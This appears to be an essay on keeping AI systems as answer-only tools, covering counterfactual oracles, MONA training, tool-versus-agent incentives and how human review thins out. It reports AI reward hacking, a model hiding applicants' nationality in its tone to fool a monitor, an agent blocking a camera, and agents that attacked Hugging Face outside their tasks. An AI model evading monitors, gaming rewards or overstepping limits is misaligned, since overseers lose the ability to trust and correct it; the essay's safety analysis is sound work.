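Announcing a 0.05 chance of failure and announcing a 0.98 chance are both accurate, but 0.98 scores better because the outcome is closer to certain. If developers select a predictor for its score on real outcomes, they will favour one that announces 0.98 and causes the bank to fail. The predictor can do this without any aim of harming banks and without making a false statement.

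The example limits the earlier claim that a classifier trained only for accuracy has no goals. The log score gives the classifier no preference about things it can't affect, such as which animal appears in an old photograph, but it does create a preference about events that the classifier's forecasts influence if the developers grade those forecasts.

LawZero's training is designed to avoid this, because what happens after an announcement doesn't count towards the Predictor's score in that training run. The surrounding code would query the Predictor for the probability that the bank fails if the Predictor announces 0.05, and if it announces 0.98. Each estimate matches its announcement, so the code has to choose between the two announcements using a rule that people have written, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm.

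The guardrail would give the same result. If the bank's risk of failure is 0.05 when the system makes no announcement, announcing 0.98 raises the log-odds of failure from about −2.9 to 3.9, a rise of 6.8 that any cautious threshold would block. Both rules select an announcement by its effects, but they do so openly and for a purpose that people have chosen.

Sometimes no announcement is accurate. Suppose regulators rescue banks that look weak, so a bank fails with probability 0.4 if its announced risk is below 0.3 and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Under the safety case, the code could then choose the announcement with the smallest error, which is just under 0.3, even though the real risk would be 0.4. It would arguably be better to give readers both probabilities and explain why they differ.

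The link between forecasts and outcomes could also return over several generations of the system. LawZero would allow a later training run to include what happened after earlier forecasts as ordinary data, which is harmless if it only teaches the Predictor about banks. But developers naturally keep designs whose forecasts come true, and some forecasts may come true because they make the world more predictable. The rule against choosing versions by their results would therefore have to cover developers' opinions of which designs work, which seems hard to enforce.

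### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle, which developers grade only on the few answers that a device hides at random, deals with the bank in another way. Let $h$ be the chance that the device hides an answer, and let $p_0$ be the bank's risk if nobody reads it. The expected score is

$$h\,\bigl[p_0 \ln q + (1-p_0)\ln(1-q)\bigr] + (1-h)\times 0$$

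The last term covers cases where people read the answer, and it is zero whatever happens to the bank. The best announcement is therefore $q = p_0$, which is 0.05 if depositors stay calm when they hear nothing. The oracle gains nothing by causing a panic, because a panic can only follow an answer that doesn't count. The oracle must not be able to tell in advance which answers the device will hide, or it would have no reason to answer the rest carefully.

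The 2025 Scientist AI paper similarly proposes asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect on anything. The question itself provides the protection, whereas Armstrong and O'Rorke's design relies on how answers are graded.

The forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, which helps when people want to prevent the predicted outcome. If an oracle predicts that a flood will drown 200 people, residents can leave and avoid those deaths. The forecast is less helpful when people want to know what will actually happen. Suppose that publishing any figure makes depositors nervous and raises the bank's risk to 0.2. The oracle would still give 0.05, which would be wrong whenever anyone read it.

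Hiding answers can also cause trouble. If depositors expect a monthly forecast and one is missing, they might start a run on the bank. The oracle would then forecast the risk during that run, and people who read the forecast in a normal month could panic. Grading is also slow. If the oracle hides one answer in 100, the developers need about 50,000 questions to get 500 grades, and they lose 500 answers that somebody may have needed.

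The developers must also grade each question separately. If they trained the oracle to maximise its total score over a year, it could use an answer that people read today to make next month's events easier to predict, and so score higher whenever the device hid a later answer.

The design doesn't work for questions that ask for a plan, because nobody can find out whether a plan succeeds if nobody reads it. For questions like these, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed an oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers. This leaves the oracle little room to manipulate anyone, but it also removes most of the novelty, because somebody has to write a list that already contains a good plan.

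### Rewarding a step before its results are known

Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a compromise between a system that only answers and an ordinary agent. It allows the system to act but changes which actions training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it:

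$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward for step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. MONA replaces all the later rewards with $a_i$, an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be, made without seeing its results. The overseer can be a person or another program. A step that would increase reward only by enabling a trick three steps later gets no extra reward unless the overseer judged the step useful anyway. The agent may still be capable of the trick, but training gives it no incentive to prepare for it.

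The researchers tested MONA on three tasks in which an early step could corrupt a later reward. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that almost any program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. Training with MONA produced better programs despite a lower measured reward.

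In the second task, the same model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then approve or refuse the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher who wanted \$5,000, it wrote that the loan was small compared with her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it added that the loan was still significant because she had little money to spare. The monitor did not object to either summary. With MONA, changing the nationality had almost no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without information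 about nationality.

In the third task, a simple simulation, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the game ended when a camera saw a box go in. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as the researchers intended. The test was fairly easy because the overseer's judgements came from a strategy that already did the task properly. When the researchers made the judgements less accurate, agents needed to look further ahead to do well, though with some settings they still avoided the trick.

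MONA works only if the judgements don't depend on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers judged each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and grading the decision that followed. The model soon began conveying nationality through its tone again.

These tests show that ordinary training can teach a model to deceive a monitor even when nobody has suggested it, and that MONA can prevent this without detecting it. But the tests were small, and the two with language models had only two steps each, so they don't show how well MONA would work over the thousands of steps that current agents take.

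MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. An agent can also gain by misleading the overseer, so the delivery firm's summary that hid the cut to drivers' breaks would still be rewarded. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge. For example, an overseer could have marked down OpenAI's clock-changing agent for taking control of the computer if that had been a separate step, but might have missed it inside a long script.

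The main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to leading Go players at first, and Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible for an agent trained with MONA to learn. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because those systems could do only limited harm. That advice looks weaker since the Hugging Face attack, which followed training that had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching a result by forbidden means.

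Developers could recover some of the lost strategies by giving the overseer better advice, for instance from a prediction market, in which people bet on how well each step will turn out. But that advice could also bring back the tricks. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary conveyed nationality and bet on a high score without telling anyone why, and the overseer would then approve the summary.

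The loss matters least where people can check the finished result. Go has exact rules for deciding who won, and Lean's kernel accepts any valid proof, however strange, so developers can reward the result directly as long as the system can't tamper with the check. They have no such check for a business strategy or a ten-year research programme. There, a strange step could be a good idea or the start of a trick, and an overseer who can't tell which it is will have to reject it.

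## Why answering systems are given the power to act

The owners of a system that only answers questions, such as Scientist AI or Karnofsky's tool, could connect it to other software whenever they liked, and the writer Gwern Branwen expects that they usually would. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, gives two reasons. People are slow at carrying out advice, so an agent is worth more to its owner than a tool. Agents also become better at answering, because they can choose their own data, computations and experiments. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure to turn tools into agents comes from the people who build and buy them.

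### The cost of waiting for people

The commercial argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a machine does a fraction $p$ of a job and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which nine go on preparing a plan and one on a manager who checks it and carries it out. If software prepares the plan 100 times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours. The manager's hour used to be a tenth of the total and is now 92% of it. Removing her would have saved 10% of the time at the start, but now it would make the job about twelve times faster. The better the tool gets, the more its owner gains by cutting her out, even if the software that replaces her has worse judgement.

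Branwen illustrates where this leads with "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a chess program. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program proposed several moves and the player picked one. By his account, games from about 2007 were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

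Commercial pressure can also change how a system chooses its output, even when people are still the ones who act on it. YouTube's recommendation software used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. YouTube replaced it with a system trained by reinforcement learning on the later effects of its recommendations, and the lead researcher called this the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Viewers still saw a list of videos, but the new system came much closer to choosing them by their effects.

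The argument is weaker where people are not the slow step. Testing a drug on patients takes years, so an afternoon of human review adds almost no delay by comparison. Branwen also accepts that regulation, rare disasters and the fear of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents. He claims that the pressure to adopt them never goes away, and it should be strongest in software, where machines can do nearly everything else in seconds.

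### Whether acting improves the answers

The other argument would apply even to an owner with no competitors. Branwen counts as an action any choice that a system makes about its own work, which covers a wide range:

| What the system chooses | What it gains | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a question to work on, and for how long | More effort on the hard parts | Nothing outside its own computation |
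| Which stored examples to learn from | Less time on cases it already gets right | Read a fixed collection |
| Which new examples to ask about | Fewer examples needed | Put questions to a person or a database |
| How to design and train a neural network | Better settings than people pick by hand | Run code on its developers' computers |
| Which experiments to run | Data that nobody has collected | Act on the thing it studies, or have somebody do so |

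The gains can be large. Suppose a program has to find which of 1,000 parcels is the lightest that jams a sorting machine, and every heavier parcel jams it too. If it tests the parcels in order of weight, it may need nearly 1,000 trials. If it always tests the middle parcel of those still in doubt, it needs about ten.

Branwen also offers a short proof that agents can never be worse. Let $A$ be the answers available to a tool, $B$ the further actions available to an agent, and $Q$ the quality of the result. Then

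$$\max_{a \in A \cup B} Q(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} Q(a)$$

because an agent can always ignore $B$ and just answer. He concedes that the agent must first learn when to leave its extra actions alone, and that training it can be harder and need much more computation. A further limit is that $Q$ measures only success at the task. The set $B$ contains the novel means as well as the useful experiments, and the inequality would still hold if the best-scoring action were to tamper with the test.

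Most of what the table lists doesn't require power over the outside world. AlphaGo learned first by predicting the moves in records of human games, then by playing against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength. It chose every move in its self-play games, and those moves had no effect beyond the computers that ran the games. A system can make all the choices in the first two rows and still be answer-only in the sense used here.

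Even a public institute with no rivals, no deadline and no interest except in correct answers would connect its system directly to a proof checker such as Lean. It could let the system choose experiments, which improves results, and have people run them, as FutureHouse did with Robin. That works for dozens of experiments, but not for a proof search that calls Lean 100,000 times. If a person spent a minute passing on each attempt, the search would take 208 eight-hour days.

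Good answers do often seem to require a system to choose its next step, and sometimes to carry it out unaided. This doesn't show that the system needs broad permissions, because access to a proof checker gives it much less power than access to the internet. But nobody can say in advance which source or program a hard question will require, so even an owner who cares only about the truth has a reason to keep adding tools.

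### Carlsmith on the incentives to build planners

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked whether companies and governments would have strong incentives to build a more specific kind of system. It would make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and its model would be good enough to show what it could gain from having power over people. He gives three reasons to expect such incentives:

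- Planning is useful. Running a business or a research project means choosing actions for their results, and a system that can't do this can't take over much of the work.
- The cheapest way to automate many tasks may be to train one general planner and adapt it. Carlsmith compares this to buyers who want tables and get flammable ones because flammable wood is the cheapest material.
- Planning might emerge without anyone asking for it, in a system trained hard enough on something else, such as predicting text.

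He puts the most weight on usefulness, and says he would be much reassured if systems that plan turned out not to be especially useful. Like Branwen, he thinks planning could help even a system that only gives information, because it has to decide what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need planning, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. He thinks people have often been wrong to infer that a machine will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. One of his examples was writing complex code, which language models had begun to do without clear signs of high-level planning. Programmers have since moved to agents that work for hours at a time, which supports his argument from usefulness, although we can't tell from the agents' output alone how much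 they plan internally.

A company could also assemble a planner from parts that don't plan. In Carlsmith's example, one program proposes business strategies, another predicts their earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen strategy into tasks. People could take over one of these jobs as a check on the rest. But he notes that if their work doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may not matter whether a person or a machine does the job.

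### Human review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted *pull requests*, which are packages of changes to shared code that an author asks colleagues to accept. The changes take effect only if somebody accepts them, so human reviewers decide whether an AI system's answer is used.

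Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average pull requests per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause all of the increase. The main estimate of its effect, which compares developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. He and colleagues found that review changed as follows:

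| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

There were about 310 pull requests at the end of the study for every 100 at the start. Of these, the number that drew a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Late in the study, the company began to let software approve some changes after an AI review, with no person involved.

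This is good evidence for the commercial argument, at least in software. When people became the slow step, the company mostly bypassed them. It also had little obvious reason to stop, because the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say the measure could miss defects and hard-to-maintain code. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, since it was keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

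Open-source projects show a similar but less clear trend. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, AI-assisted changes received 36% as many human review comments per thousand lines as changes had in early 2024, and other changes received 46% as many. Part of the fall may reflect longer changes, since the same number of comments spread over more lines gives a lower rate. About 80% of changes without detected AI use still received a human review, much as before.

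### When approval stops being a judgement

A simple model with invented figures shows why volume matters so much. Suppose a reviewer has $T = 360$ minutes a day to divide equally among $n$ changes, and a fraction $f = 0.01$ of the changes contain a serious problem. If she reads a change for $t$ minutes, her chance of missing its problem is $e^{-t/10}$. The number of problems she misses each day is then

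$$n f e^{-T/(10n)}$$

| Changes per day | Minutes for each | Chance of missing a problem | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 5% | One in about 170 days |
| 36 | 10 | 37% | One in about 8 days |
| 360 | 1 | 90% | About three a day |

With thirty times as many changes, she misses more than 500 times as many problems, because there are more problems and she catches a smaller share of them. At 360 changes a day she still approves every one, and the company's records list her as the person who decided. Formally, she is the one who acts on the system's output, but the system's choices take effect almost regardless of her judgement.

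She could read the risky changes closely and approve the others with little scrutiny. He and colleagues recommend something similar, with companies deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. This is sensible for familiar dangers, such as code that handles passwords. It helps much less against novel means, because the people who sort the changes would have to recognise the risk in a route they hadn't foreseen.

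AI companies now delegate a good deal of their own research in this way. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. People still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that an intervention doesn't show that anyone understood the work, since a researcher can send code back just because it failed.

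Bodkin and colleagues also report Anthropic's figure that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Anthropic defines this as the AI completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all three without understanding what was built. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

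Both companies measured these figures themselves, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey of how staff used the models gave little information about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. That criticism doesn't apply directly to the 26% figure, but nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable measurement to check it against.

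Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test the reviewers by picking a piece of research at short notice and asking the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on it. When a fraction $g$ of projects would fail, $k$ random audits find at least one failure with probability $1-(1-g)^k$. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding one, but if only one in 20 would, it takes 90. These audits could reveal that a laboratory was losing its understanding of its own work, though they would probably miss a single dangerous change. No AI company has tried them yet.

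### Taking the tools away again

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI moved some way in the opposite direction. On July 20, after the Hugging Face attack, it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls, and some remained paused. A serious scare can evidently outweigh commercial pressure, at least for a while.

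Restricting one model, however, did little to reduce the total amount of work. On August 7 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models.

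A developer could also block a model's tools while still letting it reply, which would turn an agent back into an answering system. This is technically simple but would be harder to sustain, because researchers and customers could switch to any model that still had its tools.

Losing tools would also make the answers worse. The model couldn't run a proof checker or search the scientific literature, and it would lose most of the other choices in the lower rows of Branwen's table. It could still write a proof, but it couldn't check the proof and revise it if a line failed. A researcher could run the check and paste in the error message so that the model could try again. She could also run the model's commands on the company's servers, and if she typed in hundreds a day without reading them, the model would have most of its tools back.

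## How much transformative value answers alone can deliver

A model without tools can still describe a drug, a battery or a proof. If most of what people want from AI comes in descriptions like these, they lose little by leaving the tools off. The case for thinking so has four steps:

1. Most of the transformative value of AI lies in new knowledge.
2. A system can deliver new knowledge as answers.
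3. People and ordinary machines can do the rest, including the testing, building and selling.
4. So nobody needs systems that act in ways people didn't foresee.

"Transformative" means producing a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true, but it could be true even if they are false. For example, automating lorry driving requires a machine that acts, but a firm that buys a self-driving lorry knows roughly what the lorry will do.

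### How much growth comes from research

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky described a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA), a system or collection of systems that does everything people now do to advance science and technology. He argued that PASTA could transform society even if it couldn't do every other human job, because of a feedback loop in which more researchers produce more ideas, including ways to make more researchers. The human population grows too slowly for this loop to run fast, but developers can copy software as often as their computers allow.

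The loop is a good reason to value new knowledge, but it isn't an argument for systems that only answer questions, because PASTA has to do *all* of the work. If software did nine-tenths of it and left the rest to people, the speed at which people work would soon limit the loop.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed the first step in 2025. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimated how much research and development (R&D) has contributed to American economic growth since 1988.

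| Part of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| All growth in labour productivity | 1.9 |
| The part that extra capital and labour don't explain (total factor productivity) | 0.8 |
| The part of total factor productivity that comes from private R&D | 0.2 |
| The part of total factor productivity that comes from public R&D | About 0.2 |

On these figures, R&D accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20%. Roughly half of the growth came from giving each worker more machines, buildings and other capital. The country also spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect automating ordinary work to be worth much more than automating research.

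The 20% is probably too low, because it is calculated as if investment were separate from research. Firms buy new machines partly because research has produced better ones. In the standard textbook model of growth, when total factor productivity rises, firms add capital until output per worker has risen by the original rise divided by labour's share of output. Epoch AI puts that share at about 0.6, so R&D's contribution becomes $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$ points, or 35% of the total, which is still a minority. Growth figures also leave out much of what people value. For example, a cure for a disease of old age would add little to output per worker.

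However, the first step is stronger than the argument needs, because new knowledge could be transformative even if ordinary automation were worth more. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating R&D alone would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. An economy growing by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing by 5% doubles in about 14. But their estimate, like Karnofsky's, is for automating all research, including laboratory work.

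### How much of research consists of answers

Amodei predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold.

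His best example is CRISPR. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If he is right about the cause of the delay, they were missing an idea that an answer-only system could have supplied. The example is a little weaker than it looks, because biologists spent part of that time on experiments to find out what CRISPR does.

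As a rough calculation, suppose major discoveries account for half of all progress and start coming ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace. If the two contributions simply add, progress is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 = 5.5$ times as fast. Fifty years of progress would then take about nine years, which is within Amodei's range, but a hundred would take about 18. The upper end of his forecast requires the routine work to speed up too.

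AlphaFold is the clearest case of an answer that changed biology. Google DeepMind's program predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and Amodei notes that it solved this problem far more effectively than people had in decades of modelling the physics. Its output is a list of atom positions, which researchers can use however they like. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured, and it left the later steps of research much as they were, because researchers can't tell from a protein's shape what a drug that fits it will do to a patient.

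Amodei describes something broader than AlphaFold, a "virtual biologist" that does all of a biologist's work, including running experiments. It might do this by controlling robots or by "simply telling humans which experiments to run", as a professor directs graduate students. The second arrangement is close to how Robin worked. Amodei's forecast therefore requires a great many experiments, but humans could perform them, and none would have to seem strange to a biologist.

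Erdil and Barnett doubt that thinking is the larger part of a researcher's job. They took 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, such as writing articles and advising physicians. The other eight included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six that reasoning alone could handle.

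These labels are guesses, and they measure something slightly different from whether an answer would be enough. For example, Erdil and Barnett include planning and directing studies among the eight, but a system could deliver much of a study plan as text. Still, a system that only answers could not prepare a tissue sample, so someone else would have to do it.

Some of the delay in research comes from routine work rather than ideas or experiments. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), the two institutes are using Claude agents for the analysis, annotation and coordination that can stretch projects into years. An answer-only system could annotate any data it received. Coordination is harder to do with answers alone, because somebody has to send messages and chase replies, but it hardly requires surprising methods.

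### Why faster discovery may barely speed up a drug

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. (These figures are invented.) If software makes discovery $s$ times faster, the total in years is

$$T(s) = 8 + \frac{4}{s}$$

When $s = 10$, the total is 8.4 years. Even if discovery took no time, the total would be 8 years, so the whole process could be at most 1.5 times faster. Amdahl's law applies here too, with trials as the slow step instead of the manager.

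The law also gives a rough estimate of the speedup that Erdil and Barnett's list implies. If the 14 tasks took equal time and software did six of them instantly, a medical scientist would work $14/8 = 1.75$ times as fast.

Better answers could also make trials more likely to succeed, which the drug calculation leaves out. Suppose that one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches patients, and that each attempt takes the full 12 years. Each successful drug then takes 120 years of project time on average. Speeding up discovery tenfold reduces this to 84 years. If better predictions also raise the success rate to three in ten, the average falls to $8.4/0.3 = 28$ years. Each drug still takes 8.4 years to arrive, but the same amount of project time produces more than four times as many drugs as it did originally. In reality many failures come early, so the saving would differ.

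A drug that works very well also needs a smaller trial. Amodei thinks that much of the slowness of trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each of two groups is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. With a small benefit, $d = 0.2$, each group needs about 400 patients. With a large one, $d = 0.8$, it needs about 25. But 25 patients can't establish that a drug is safe. If a dangerous side effect occurs in one patient in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

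The eight years of trials and approval could also be shorter. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he considers about a year from end to end a realistic delay for a drug that clearly works. If trials and approval took one year instead of eight, the total would fall from 12 years to five, even if discovery took as long as before. Making discovery ten times faster would then cut the total to 1.4 years, which makes the whole process 3.6 times faster. With eight years of trials and approval, the same speedup in discovery makes the process only 1.4 times faster. So the value of an answer depends heavily on how quickly people can test it. The vaccines also show that ordinary institutions can sometimes speed up testing a great deal.

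### More code but few more releases

Answers should turn into products more easily in software than in medicine, because software has no clinical trials. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first completed lines of code, the second edited code alongside the developer, and the third worked alone on a whole task. The study compared each developer with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

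| What the researchers counted | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the work people still do in reviewing changes and deciding what to publish.

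They express this as an *elasticity of substitution*, written $\sigma$, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If AI output and human effort have equal weight and AI output becomes unlimited while human effort stays the same, the standard formula for combining them gives a maximum gain of

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)} \quad \text{for } \sigma < 1$$

| Elasticity | Where the figure comes from | Greatest possible gain |
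|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | Amdahl's law | 2 times |
| 0.7 | Labour and capital in American manufacturing | 5 times |
| 1 or more | | No limit |

The equal weights are an assumption, so the last column only shows how sensitive the limit is. Erdil and Barnett use the manufacturing figure to argue that AI systems improving their own software would run short of computing power for experiments before becoming ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself, where a figure above 1 would remove the bottleneck.

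Demirer and colleagues' results count against the third step of the argument, at least for now. People didn't keep up with what AI produced, even in a field where they can copy and distribute finished products almost for free. But the results don't show that AI needs wider powers. Many of the developers studied already used agents, and a company that wanted more releases could automate its reviews and publishing with software that takes only actions the company has specified.

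Such a company might still gain little, because customers are a bottleneck too. The study found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of the new apps found almost no audience. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not yet discovered them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

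### Slow adoption

The work of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centres on the gap between a capability and its use. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation of that work, divides technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and the slow adoption of that tool by law firms is diffusion. In O'Reilly's summary of the argument, adoption sets the pace of change and depends on economic, social and physical conditions that a better model doesn't alter.

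If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even a large number of excellent answers would change society slowly. Agents would face the same delay, and probably a longer one. A law firm risks less by reading a system's memo than by letting the system file documents in court, so it will want more evidence before allowing the filing. Slow adoption should therefore lower expectations of AI in the near future, but it is a poor reason to prefer agents to answers.

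Slow adoption doesn't rule out a transformation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects would not make AI similar to earlier technologies, because a slow change can still be different in kind. This seems right, and the industrial revolution took generations. The four-step argument depends on whether anything prevents answers from eventually having their effect, and slow adoption only delays that effect.

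### Services with limits

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued that a large enough collection of AI services, including services that develop new services, could do anything useful that a single general agent could do. In his view, people value AI for particular services, such as translating a text, driving a car or designing a spacecraft. LessWrong's reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Many services act on the world rather than only giving answers, so Drexler's argument does not depend on answers alone being enough.

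Drexler applied this to medicine in reply to Soares, who had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler argued that nobody would organise research that way. One service would model cells, another would run an experiment, and others would compare proposals or help manage a project. Committees, regulators and patients would make many of the decisions, as the law already requires. None of the services would have "cure cancer" as its task, so none would have a reason to kidnap anyone.

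Designing a machine would work similarly. One service would discuss the customer's wishes, another would turn them into a technical specification, and a third would generate designs and test them in simulation. People would then choose what to build. Drexler thinks their involvement adds value and need not slow the work much, because the design is meant to give them what they want.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a retrospective four years later, Drexler judged that his model of AI as services still fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from what he expected. Companies do sell AI largely as services, but many of those services now run on a general model, and his confidence that limited tasks would keep systems in line looks less justified. He wrote that components under strong pressure to perform would have "no spare time to daydream about world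 domination". Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face each had one limited task, and hundreds of them also worked on an elaborate project outside it.

Drexler partly anticipated this, warning that services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour when connected. He relied on differences between systems to prevent them from colluding, but OpenAI's agents were mostly copies of one model and shared a message board. The incident is therefore strong evidence that giving each agent a small task is not enough, but weaker evidence against the more varied arrangement he recommended.

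### What people lose by allowing only foreseen actions

Preparing tissue samples, running clinical trials and operating lorries all require action, so the third step is true only if people or ordinary machines can do enough of this work. Where they can't, AI may have to act, but not necessarily in ways nobody foresaw. For example, a robot could prepare 10,000 samples by an approved method without using any novel means.

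The cost of insisting on foreseen actions is

$$\text{gap} = \max_{a \in A} V(a) - \max_{a \in F} V(a)$$

where $A$ contains every course of action open to the system, $F$ contains those that use only kinds of action people have foreseen and allowed, and $V$ is the value to everyone affected. What matters is the kind of action. A van that takes a side street around a burst water main is still within $F$, even if nobody predicted the burst.

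Since $F$ is part of $A$, the gap can't be negative, by the same reasoning as Branwen's proof about agents and tools. But $V$ counts harm as well as success, so a system that chooses from $A$ by a measure narrower than $V$ can easily do worse than one confined to $F$, as the delivery firm's second system did.

The gap also shrinks if the system can ask for approval. When it finds a promising route of a new kind, it can describe the route to people, and if they approve, the route joins $F$. The project then loses only the time spent waiting. Suppose a research project takes 10,000 steps, one step in 200 calls for a new kind of action, and each approval takes ten minutes. The 50 requests add 500 minutes, about one working day, to a project that may last months, and they are few enough for a person to read properly. This depends on the system asking when it should, which OpenAI's agents did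 not do.

| Kind of value | Action it needs | Likely cost of allowing only foreseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems and other formal results | Running a proof checker | Almost none |
| Drugs and materials | Experiments, trials and manufacturing | Delay when an experiment needs a new substance or machine |
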